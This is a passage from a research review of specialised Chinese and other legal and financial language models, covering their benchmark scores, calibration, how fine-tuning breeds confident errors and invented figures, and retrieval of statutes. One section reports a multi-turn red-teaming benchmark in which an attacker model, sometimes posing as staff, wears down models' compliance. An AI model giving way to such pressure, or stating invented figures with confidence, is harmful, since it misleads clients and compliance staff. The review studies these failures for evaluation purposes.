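| DianJin-R1-7B (financial, built on Qwen2.5-7B) | 27.25 | 11.13 | 15.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.24 | 33.66 | 39.99 |
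| Qwen3-14B | 50.77 | 37.52 | 43.15 |
| GPT-4o | 37.76 | 67.13 | 48.34 |

DianJin-R1-7B has almost twice the precision of its base model and one and a half times the recall. But it misses about eight errors in nine, and nearly three quarters of its warnings are false. The documents contain 4.2 errors on average, so it would find about one error for every two documents, and a compliance officer would still have to read everything. Two second-year finance students who checked 100 of the documents averaged an F1 of 63.63.

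Fin-R1 has the same base, and its F1 fell to 3.19. The detailed figures He and colleagues give for it contradict one another, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers conclude that the base model largely determines how well a specialised model can do, and the comparison with Qwen3-8B supports this. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model of the next generation, added 30 points, while DianJin's financial training added six. Even with its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B scored 17.44, more than DianJin.

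Two models made from one base are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and neither was trained on this task. When He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 passages, roughly half of them with planted errors, its F1 rose from 43.15 to 53.85, while its results on five other financial tasks hardly changed. Training for the exact task therefore helped more than DianJin's broader financial training had. Some of the gain may not carry over to real documents, because the team used GPT-4o to plant errors in nearly the same way for training and testing, so the model could learn to recognize GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the team discarded planted errors that GPT-4o did not confirm when it checked them again.

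Three of the paper's authors work at Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, which develops both Qwen and DianJin. The results are unfavourable to DianJin but favour Qwen as a base model. On a small set of 56 English documents, Qwen3-8B scored 38.64 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.90, so Llama had no advantage even in its strongest language.

### Advising clients

A client who asks for advice may leave out a fact that decides the answer. *RealFin* tests how models handle such omissions, using questions in the style of two professional exams, one in English for investment analysts and one in Chinese for accountants. The team removed a necessary fact from each question but kept the original answer as the expected one. In one example, the complete question says that a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The team removed the size of the fall and had GPT-5.1-mini choose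 it from four options. The model chose 25 and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100. When the team replaced that option with "none of the above", the model chose 20.

RealFin is also an independent test of XuanYuan3-70B, which Du Xiaoman built on Llama 3 70B. XuanYuan3 scored 58.5% on the complete English questions, compared with 74% to 81% for five general models. It scored 11.2% on the complete Chinese questions, but this figure is not credible. All seven models that the RealFin team ran on its own machines scored between 3% and 14% on the Chinese questions, while all seven that it reached through their developers' online services scored between 69% and 81%. A fault in the set-up or the marking would explain this split better than the team's explanation, which is weak understanding of concepts.

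When "none of the above" was the right answer, XuanYuan3 chose it for 84.7% of the English questions and 61.7% of the Chinese ones. But its explanations identified the missing fact in only 8.4% of the English cases and 5.1% of the Chinese ones, while it reported average confidence of about 93 and 88 out of 100. Fin-R1, with a tenth of the parameters, identified the missing fact in more than 40% of cases in both languages. The two models differ in size, base model and training method, and the team did not test Llama 3 70B, so the results cannot show what Du Xiaoman's training improved or worsened.

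Some of the altered questions also seem to have no information missing. One published example asks at what level tax must be imposed for a partnership to have pass-through taxation, and the answer is the individual partners. If "none of the above" replaces that answer, a model can reject the other options for a good reason and still fail the check on its explanation. More misleadingly, RealFin's appendix presents XuanYuan3's rise from 25.8% to 96.7% on Chinese auditing questions as a benefit of optimisation, although the two figures come from the same model answering different sets of questions.

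On CNFinBench's compliance task, Ding and colleagues found that models used terms such as "know your customer" more accurately than they applied the policies those terms refer to. The models often described a general aim instead of the specific duty that the Anti-Money Laundering Law sets. TouchstoneGPT scored 54.4 on this task, about twice as high as the Llama models, but FinGPT-mt scored only 6.2.

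A single question also shows little about how a model behaves under pressure. In CNFinBench's longer dialogues, an attacking model has four turns to persuade the tested model to break the rules. The tested model's score starts at 100 and falls with each violation.

| Model | Inducement to crime | Attacker poses as staff | Pressure on financial judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.9 | 42.5 | 69.4 |
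| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 44.6 | 75.1 |
| FinGPT-mt | 33.1 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 55.7 | 40.4 | 75.4 |
| TouchstoneGPT-7B | 61.6 | 52.3 | 61.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.2 | 57.0 | 90.5 |

Most models did worst when the attacker posed as an engineer or colleague. Across all models, the average number of violations in these dialogues rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth. GPT-5 scored 99.9 when an attack of this kind came in a single message, but 44.6 when it was spread over four turns. Ding and colleagues report the turn-by-turn figures only as averages across all models, so they don't show whether violations rise faster in financial models than in general ones.

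### The best evidence for specialisation

The strongest Chinese result is in insurance. In *Design, Results and Industry Implications*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on CUFEInse, a set of 14,430 insurance questions. The team comes from the Central University of Finance and Economics and a company laboratory, Zetavision AI Lab. Ant Group's specialised model, Finix-S1, scored 85.28 on insurance theory, close behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.00. Finix-S1 came first on insurance law, with 93.05, and on the exam for insurance salespeople, with 89.67.

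Results differed in actuarial mathematics, which insurers use to set premiums and reserves. Gemini scored 86.06 and was the only model above 80. Most models scored below 40, including Fin-R1 with 15.98. Zhou and colleagues also report that specialised models had weaknesses in compliance and in adapting to insurers' business. They list Finix-S1 as a closed model of undisclosed size, without naming its base, so readers cannot tell how much the training contributed to its scores. The scores do show that a specialised model can compete with the best general models of 2025.

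Exact comparisons on English-centred bases exist, but for European languages. The French company Dragon LLM trained five models on about two million examples in English, French and German, more than half of them financial. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work for the company, compares the models with their bases. The table counts the results of the three largest models on 13 English financial tasks.

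| Base model | Better after training | Worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Only Qwen comes close to consistently outperforming its original version after financial training, although Caillaut and colleagues make that claim for their models in general. Qwen's accuracy on finance exam questions rose from 80% to 86%, while Llama's rose from 81% to 83% and Gemma's stayed at 75%. The largest gain was in classifying financial texts as positive or negative, where Qwen's score rose from 0.44 to 0.85. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

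Caillaut and colleagues also gave the models financial documents and asked questions about them. For the Llama version, the rate of incorrect statements fell from 0.34 to 0.22, but the share of statements that the documents supported also fell, from 0.90 to 0.84. They blame the drop in supported statements partly on the language model that marked the answers, which sometimes penalised short ones. They also found that many of the reference answers were poor, which makes the fall in incorrect statements less certain too.

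Financial training lowered Qwen3 32B's score on a programming test from 0.88 to 0.50. This could matter to a bank that wants the same model to answer questions about a portfolio and write the code that analyses it.

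## How fine-tuning can produce confident errors

Fine-tuning can make it harder for a user to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones, even as accuracy rises. Most of the scores so far count right answers and do not measure this effect.

### Measuring confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its answer, asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. These measures can differ. Someone using a chat program usually sees none of them and can judge the model's confidence only from the wording of its answer.

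A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*. The program compares each bin's share of correct answers with its average confidence, and gives larger bins more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

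Suppose a firm tests a model on 1,000 legal questions before and after fine-tuning. The figures are invented.

| Confidence | Answers before | Right | Wrong | Answers after | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 10 | 700 | 540 | 160 |
| 65% | 400 | 260 | 140 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| 35% | 400 | 150 | 250 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 680 | 320 |

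Fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. Before fine-tuning, the lowest bin is the only one that is off, and only slightly (37.5% right at 35% confidence), so the ECE is 0.4 × 2.5, or 1 percentage point. Afterwards, only 77.1% of the answers in the top bin are right at 95% confidence, and the ECE is 0.7 × 17.9 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or about 15 points.

Suppose the firm's lawyers check every answer whose confidence score is below 90% and correct all the errors they see. With the original model, they check 800 answers and 10 errors reach clients. With the fine-tuned model, they check only 300 answers, but 160 errors reach clients.

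Real models can also be more accurate and yet make more confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three general models on calculating figures from American company filings. Each model answered every question eight more times, and an answer counted as confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Qwen3-8B got 69.9% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 8B got 60.1%, but 19% of Qwen's answers were both confident and wrong, compared with 5% of Llama's. Qwen therefore made about three and a half times as many confident errors. Neither model had special financial training.

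Even ordinary instruction tuning can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models with their instruction-tuned versions on English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. Chinese legal and financial chat models go through the same kind of tuning, or start from a model that already has.

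### Training on facts the model did not know

When a developer trains a model on an answer it could not give before, the model has to store a new fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects facts the model had already learned. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

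PaLM learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% after five to ten passes through the data, then fell to 38.8% by 50 passes, by which point the model had learned every training example. The damage was far greater when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on facts that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

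A simple formula fits the results for the mixed training sets well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. Accuracy therefore falls by about 0.8 points each time *u* rises by 0.1. The harm also spread to other subjects. For example, training on unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders.

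Among the early Chinese projects, LaWGPT's developers went through their instruction data 20 times and Cornucopia's ten times, long enough for such damage to appear if the same pattern holds. Before fine-tuning, a model built on LLaMA could probably reproduce few article numbers from Chinese laws, so much of its legal training data would count as unknown.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When they left those new facts out of the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

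They also looked for the cause by teaching the model invented places. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million realistic names, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. A million codes cost at most four. The model represents similar names by similar vectors, so an adjustment that places Bergadena in Greece also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece. In their account, the risk of forgetting a fact rises as this ratio falls:

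*m* / (*η* × √(*S* / *d*))

Here *m* is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step), *S* is the total overlap between the old fact and the new ones, and *d* is the length of the vectors. The model therefore loses weakly stored facts first. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a guide to which facts are most at risk, not as a way to calculate exact rates.

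Legal citations seem especially prone to this kind of interference. Article 675 of the Civil Code governs when a borrower must repay a loan, and Article 676 governs interest on late repayment, but the two citations differ by only one digit. Kaplan and colleagues did not test statutes, so the size of the effect in law is unknown.

Both teams measured wrong answers rather than confidence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model starts making overconfident wrong predictions as soon as it begins to learn facts about the people in its training data. Fine-tuning the model on new people then quickly damaged its knowledge of the earlier ones. Even when a model can repeat a new fact, it may not be able to use it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2, the family behind XuanYuan-70B, did not reason reliably about new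 information after being fine-tuned on questions and answers that contained it.

### Answers that never say "I don't know"

If every training answer cites an article of law and reaches a conclusion, the model is given no examples of admitting ignorance. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research which found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. A legal model trained this way would therefore cite an article even when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

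The experiment with invented places suggests that the habit of always answering is not the main reason models forget. The realistic names and the random codes all came with definite answers, yet only the names caused much forgetting. But the experiment tested facts the model had known before, so it does not show what a model does when asked about something it never knew. The habit could matter more in that case. Some Chinese training data does teach restraint. For example, the Lawyer LLaMA team wrote consultations in which the adviser asks the client for missing facts.

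Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are right. Du Xiaoman trained XuanYuan3 with a reward model, which may help explain why it stayed so confident on RealFin's questions with missing facts. However, RealFin did not test XuanYuan3's base model for comparison.

Tuned models are also overconfident in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models rated the same answer 16 to 27 points higher on average when it appeared as their own, depending on the confidence measure. Asking a legal model whether it is sure of its answer is therefore a poor check.

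### Forgotten skills and outdated law

Specialist training can weaken general skills. This is apparently why most of the legal models in LawBench scored lower when the prompt included a worked example. The loss can lead to confident errors if the weakened skill had helped prevent them. Suppose a bank tells a model to answer only from an attached prospectus and to flag any missing figure. A model that has become worse at following instructions may supply the figure from memory, and the answer will look the same as one taken from the document.

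Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at judging whether its own answers are right. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In one case, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points on a test of common misconceptions. When the learning rate was adjusted during training in response to the loss, the score worsened by 9.1 points.

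Outdated law in the training text can produce confident errors even if training works perfectly. From 2015, Chinese courts enforced interest on private loans of up to 24% a year. In August 2020 the Supreme People's Court changed the limit to four times the one-year loan prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, or 15.4% at the time. A model trained only on thousands of judgments from the earlier period would probably still give 24% a high probability, because its training text doesn't include the new limit.

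A calibration test can miss this error if its answer key also dates from before August 2020, because the test then counts 24% as right and the model appears well calibrated. Fine-tuning the model on the new limit might correct the answer, but training on an unfamiliar fact could also damage similar ones. None of the experiments on new facts includes a rule that changed, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

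### Invented figures in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, compared two financial models with the general model they were built on, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, working entirely in English. They trained the first on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks. For the second, they added 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations, making about 3,500 examples in all. They trained both with a memory-saving form of LoRA and a single pass through the data.

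They then had each model summarise 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from American annual reports. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, although some of these gave percentages. A program checked the summaries for claims that the source did not support, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of summaries the program flagged.

| Type of unsupported claim | Base model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
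|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| Amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Implied claim, such as "debt remained stable" | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

Li and Liu write that fine-tuning made the model worse at all three levels, but their own figures show that it improved at the third level, implied claims. They attribute this to the detector, which they say flagged the base model for repeating phrases from the source. A check by two people partly supports this explanation, since eight of the nine false alarms at this level came from the base model. But the two agreed with each other only moderately, so the results for implied claims are weak evidence either way. The abstract also gives 98% where the tables give 90.8%.

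The evidence on currency amounts is much stronger. When the source contained no absolute amounts, the base model invented one in 0.8% of summaries, while the two fine-tuned models did so in 96.7% and 90.0%. The same figures recurred in unrelated summaries, with "USD 3.3 billion" appearing in 37% of the first model's output and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's. One source said only that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142%. The first model omitted this and reported total revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%. Nvidia's actual revenue that year was about USD 130 billion.

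The models had evidently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and supplied these figures even when the source did not. A buyer could easily miss this problem by looking at other scores from the same experiment. On a five-point scale, the first fine-tuned model's score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A separate version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, compared with none for the base model. That training improved its arithmetic but gave it no practice in leaving out figures missing from the source.

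Li and Liu also argue that the problem got worse because of the added questions and calculations, not the larger amount of data. They trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and it invented currency amounts in 64.6% of summaries. But this model often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything, so the comparison is imperfect.

These rates cannot be applied to Chinese models. Li and Liu tested no Chinese text, no model adapted to Chinese and only one base model. Their training set was tiny and synthetic, whereas the DISC-FinLLM team used about 250,000 examples and Du Xiaoman used millions. The odd, repeated amounts suggest that the training examples were too similar. The fault could still occur in any language, and Chinese annual reports also have a standard form that a model can learn to fill in. A Chinese developer could repeat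 the test by asking a model to summarise passages that contain no amounts, then checking the summaries with a detector that recognises units such as 万元 (ten thousand yuan) and 亿元 (a hundred million yuan).

### Calibration after specialist training in Chinese

In *Chinese-Jev*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's accuracy and calibration before and after specialist training in Chinese. The model, also called Chinese-Jev, is small, with about 322 million parameters, and chooses among given options rather than writing text. Its developers trained a multilingual model on 10 million general decisions in Chinese, then made separate versions for medicine, law and finance. The table compares each specialist version with the general version it came from, in percentages.

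| Field | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39.77 | 87.65 | 17.33 | 7.25 |
| Law | 38.76 | 60.10 | 15.37 | 17.45 |
| Finance | 35.39 | 64.72 | 14.43 | 11.55 |
| Average | 37.97 | 70.82 | 15.71 | 12.08 |

Calibration improved clearly in medicine and somewhat in finance, so specialist training does not always harm it. In law, accuracy rose by 21 points but calibration became slightly worse, with ECE rising by two points, which shows that better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. The amount of training data does not explain the difference between law and finance, since both specialist models had 24,000 examples, compared with three million for the medical model.

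The general version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.78% on general questions but 15.37% on legal ones, so a model that is well calibrated in everyday Chinese may be poorly calibrated in a specialised field. A lower ECE also does not guarantee fewer confident errors. If a model moves many more answers into its highest-confidence bin, the number of wrong answers there can rise even as their share falls. Wang and colleagues do not report that number. Their results also cannot show how a model such as XuanYuan words an answer, because Chinese-Jev only picks options.

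### Are poor data and small models to blame?

A developer could argue that these faults come from careless training sets and weak base models, and that a well-funded project would avoid them. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Dragon LLM's financial version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained on about two million examples, made fewer incorrect statements about supplied documents than its base model did, whereas Li and Liu's models became far worse after training on a few thousand.

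Larger models also lose less calibration, though they still lose some. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, tuning and the chat format together raised ECE by 10 points in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and by 5 in the 70B version. The increase was 20 points for the 4B version of Qwen3 and 10 for the 30B, and 36 points for the 4B version of Gemma 3 and 14 for the 27B. The pattern fits He and colleagues' view that the base model largely limits what financial fine-tuning can achieve.

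Better data does not fully solve the problem of new facts, however. The facts that Gekhman and colleagues taught PaLM were true, but they did harm because they were new to the model, so checking the training answers for errors would not have helped. Chinese base models may therefore have an advantage. If a model has been pretrained on many Chinese statutes, fewer facts in a legal training set will be new to it than to a model built on LLaMA. Nobody has yet reported testing this by training both kinds of model on the same legal data.

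### Training methods that reduce the errors

The simplest measure is to stop training early, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. Developers can also remove facts that are new to the model from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues found that this prevented most of the damage from further training and barely reduced accuracy at the early stopping point. But a legal developer may be training the model precisely because it lacks knowledge of the law, and would then have to supply the removed facts another way, such as through retrieval.

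Mixing familiar material into the training data gives some protection against confident errors. The method in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* adds a small number of known facts late in training to reduce hallucination. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that repeating old material during fine-tuning helps only partly.

Kaplan and colleagues got better results with self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and then continued with this loss:

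*L* = *L*(task) + *λL*(difference from the copy)

The second part grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's, and *λ* sets its weight. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. With 15,000 ordinary English instructions, the method cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Training only the attention matrices also protected old facts, but the model learned about 1% of the new ones. This might suit a team that only wants to teach a style. But it does not prevent invented figures, because Li and Liu also trained only these matrices and their models still picked up stock amounts.

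Developers can also train a model to abstain. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without this change, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, but right answers also fell from 43 to about 36. A law firm might accept that trade-off more readily than a company selling a general chat service.

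Recalibration corrects a model's confidence without changing its answers. In the invented example, the firm could relabel the 700 answers in the top bin as 77% confident, because that is how often they were right. This would lower the ECE but would not show which 160 were wrong. A more useful method has to give right and wrong answers different scores.

Training a model to report its confidence can make that confidence more reliable. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training lowered GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that its confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Some of the benefit carried over to fields outside the training data, including law, which was tested with LegalBench, a set of mainly American legal tasks in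 English.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. They show the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then ask how confident it is in that answer. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure. But three of the four answers shown for each question were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved the score. The method may help less with a model whose answers are mostly right.

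### Finding confident errors from the inside

A model's internal calculations can contain signs of an error that its output does not reveal. Wang used a probe, a small classifier that reads the vectors inside the model as it writes. The probe averages the vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and calculates

score = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the average vector, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from answers marked right or wrong, and *σ* turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. This adds almost no computing time.

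On FinQA, a set of questions about company filings, Wang looked at the answers that all eight repeats matched. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one from this group, the probe scored the right one higher 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The best single signal from the output, such as the answer's probability, did so 55% to 62% of the time. But a probe trained on a model with random weights reached about 63% across all answers, apparently by using surface features of the text, so the fair baseline is higher than the 50% expected by chance.

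The probe would help reviewers choose which answers to check. If they could read 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, using the probe to choose them would find 45% of all errors and 40% of the confident ones, so most confident errors would still be missed. Asking the model whether its answers were true would find 37% of all errors and 23% of the confident ones.

A Chinese bank could use the method only with a model whose weights it holds, and it would need its own set of marked answers. Those answers would have to be current, since a probe trained on an outdated answer key would score answers based on outdated law as correct. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, the probe lost 7 to 16 points and usually did worse than the output signals. Wang did not test the method on Chinese, free-text advice or any specialised model.

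The alternative is a second model that compares the finished answer with the source. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested one on American filings and found that it missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of hallucinations, depending on the type. An improved version classified 95.6% of answers correctly, but its instructions let it compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank asking a new question would not have.

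## Looking up the law and the figures instead of recalling them

With retrieval, a search program finds statutes, cases or data that fit the question, and the model receives their text along with the question before it answers. The model can then use the text of a statute's article instead of recalling it, and a program or a lawyer can check the answer against the same article.

### How exactly models recall statutes

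Models quote Chinese statutes badly from memory. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten general models on the 306 national statutes of mainland China, including earlier versions, split into 64,849 entries by article, paragraph and subparagraph, as courts cite them. The models had to identify a provision's number from its text and, in a separate task, recite the text from the number.

Doubao-1.5-Pro was the most accurate at identifying the right article (58.8%), followed by DeepSeek-V3 (56.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (55.8%). Across all ten models, accuracy was only about a third as high for the exact paragraph as for the article.

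The models that are best at identifying a provision aren't always the best at quoting it. DeepSeek-R1 beat Doubao by nearly five points at naming the exact paragraph but came fourth at reciting the text, where Doubao came first. Models that were good at naming the article also tended to quote well (a correlation of 0.83), but the correlation between naming the exact subparagraph and quoting well was much weaker (0.42).

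Even Doubao's recitations needed an average of 48 single-character corrections. Xu and colleagues put this at one error in eleven characters, which would require the provisions to average more than 500 characters. The correct answers they print are all shorter than 100, so the true error rate is probably much higher. Some errors also change what the law says. DeepSeek-R1 quoted one article of the Criminal Procedure Law correctly, then added a garbled version of another, in which seized property goes to the court instead of the state treasury.

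Xu and colleagues also treat refusals as failures. DeepSeek-R1, for example, declined to quote the Company Law of December 2023, gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, and referred the user to the official database. A lawyer would much prefer that to an invented article. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and none had special legal training.

### One question, from search to citation

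Cui and colleagues show what ChatLaw's search function returned for a worker who writes that their company suddenly wants to dismiss them for no reason and asks what to do.

The system first rewrites the question, because the worker uses the everyday word 辞退 (dismiss), while the Labour Contract Law uses 解除劳动合同 (terminating the labour contract). In ChatLaw, a separate model extracts keywords, in this case company, labour dispute, contract, dismissal and compensation. *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between everyday and legal wording as still a problem. It presents a model trained to write the identifier of the relevant provision directly, and reports better results than ordinary search.

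The program then searches. A keyword search looks for the same words, while a vector search compares meanings. It turns the question and each article into vectors, *q* and *d*, and calculates

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. ChatLaw combines each keyword's vector *k*ᵢ with the vector *s* of the whole question:

*v*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ/‖*k*ᵢ‖ + *α* *s*/‖*s*‖

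An article's score is the sum of its similarities to all the *v*ᵢ, and *α* sets how much the whole question counts. The same method can search cases. *LegalEvolver* (2026) describes a criminal-case system that has separate search tools for statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines.

Next, the program ranks the results and keeps the best few. For the dismissed worker, ChatLaw's printed results are Articles 41 and 37 of the Labour Contract Law. Their wording is close to the question because both are about ending an employment contract, but neither helps, since Article 41 covers mass layoffs and Article 37 covers workers who resign. The worker needs Articles 48 and 87, under which someone dismissed unlawfully can ask to keep the job or claim twice the normal severance pay, and Article 47, which sets normal severance at one month's wages per year of service.

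The model should then receive the text of these articles, each with the name and date of the law, and an instruction to answer from them. If the worker earned 10,000 yuan a month for four years, normal severance would be 40,000 yuan and the claim 80,000. A good answer would add that the amount owed depends on whether the employer had a lawful ground for dismissal, which cannot be determined from the question.

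Finally, each citation has to be checked. A program can confirm that the article exists, that the quotation matches, and that this version was in force on the day of the dismissal. A lawyer, or at least a second model, has to judge whether the article supports the sentence that cites it.

### When the answer is a figure

If the investor in the earlier example asks in mid-October for a listed bank's net profit for last quarter, the latest figures may be those for the first half of the year, because mainland companies have until the end of October to publish their third-quarter reports. The half-year report generally gives profit for all six months, so the system has to subtract the first quarter's profit to get the second quarter's.

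A bank's reports use nearly the same wording every year, so a vector search can easily return the wrong year's report. Each stored figure needs to be labelled with its company, period, publication date and unit, and the program should filter by these labels before it compares wording. The answer should state the period and publication date so the investor can see whether the figure is current.

A model can use an outdated law even when the page shows its date. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with web search on, for Article 82 of the Securities Law as it stood on 31 August 2014. It found a page dated 29 December 1998 and identified the date, but used the text because two other pages seemed to support it. That text, on takeover bids, had moved to Article 89 in 2005. By 2014, Article 82 banned the use of misappropriated public funds to trade securities.

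### What the ChatLaw and Lawyer LLaMA teams measured

Cui and colleagues first tried ordinary database searches, which worked poorly, and then vector search, which was unreliable for vague questions. They added the keyword model and trained another small model on 937,000 case examples to link questions to provisions. They say this greatly reduces hallucination, but they don't publish results without the search for comparison. Their only scored test uses bar exam questions, and they attribute ChatLaw's lead over GPT-4 on that test to training on many questions of the same type.

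Huang and colleagues made that comparison for Lawyer LLaMA in 2023. They asked the model the 37 marriage questions they had used to compare training sets, both with and without three retrieved articles. The table shows what percentage of the answers that mentioned an article contained each error.

| Error | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an article that does not exist | 64.8 | 25.9 |
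| Gives the wrong law or article number | 60.2 | 14.8 |

Retrieval clearly helped, but a quarter of the answers that used it still contained an invented article of law. The search was one weak point. On a separate set of questions for which legal professionals had marked the necessary articles, the top search result covered 54% of those articles on average, and the top three covered 81%.

The model also tended to quote every article it received. One user asked about a duty to support a stepdaughter, and the search returned an article on adoption along with two relevant ones. The model then made the duty depend on whether the child's biological parents had agreed to an adoption. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues mixed irrelevant articles into the training examples. A version trained only with relevant articles gave redundant answers 26.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as the version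 trained with the mix.

### Adapt, retrieve, revise

A search works better when its wording resembles the statute's. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reformulating Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models as Adapt-Retrieve-Revise*, therefore had a small legal model draft an answer and searched with the draft instead of the question. GPT-4 then wrote the final answer from the question, the draft and the retrieved text. The small model was Baichuan-7B, a Chinese base model, trained further on 50 billion tokens of statutes and judgments and then on 70,000 instructions, of which 18,000 were legal.

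They tested each set-up on 250 questions per task.

| Set-up | Applicable article | Criminal charge | Legal questions | Bar exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 61.7 | 70.7 | 12.0 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4, search with the question | 72.0 | 74.0 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Legal model alone | 83.0 | 82.9 | 41.9 | 39.8 | 61.9 |
| Legal model, search with the question | 77.3 | 81.3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
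| Legal model drafts and revises | 84.1 | 82.7 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 63.6 |
| Legal model drafts, GPT-4 revises | 90.6 | 86.9 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 78.7 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4's average score by ten points but did not improve the small model's. Wan and colleagues conclude that the small model could barely judge evidence. Most of the full method's benefit came from having a stronger model revise the draft, since the average was 15 points higher when GPT-4 revised it than when the small model did.

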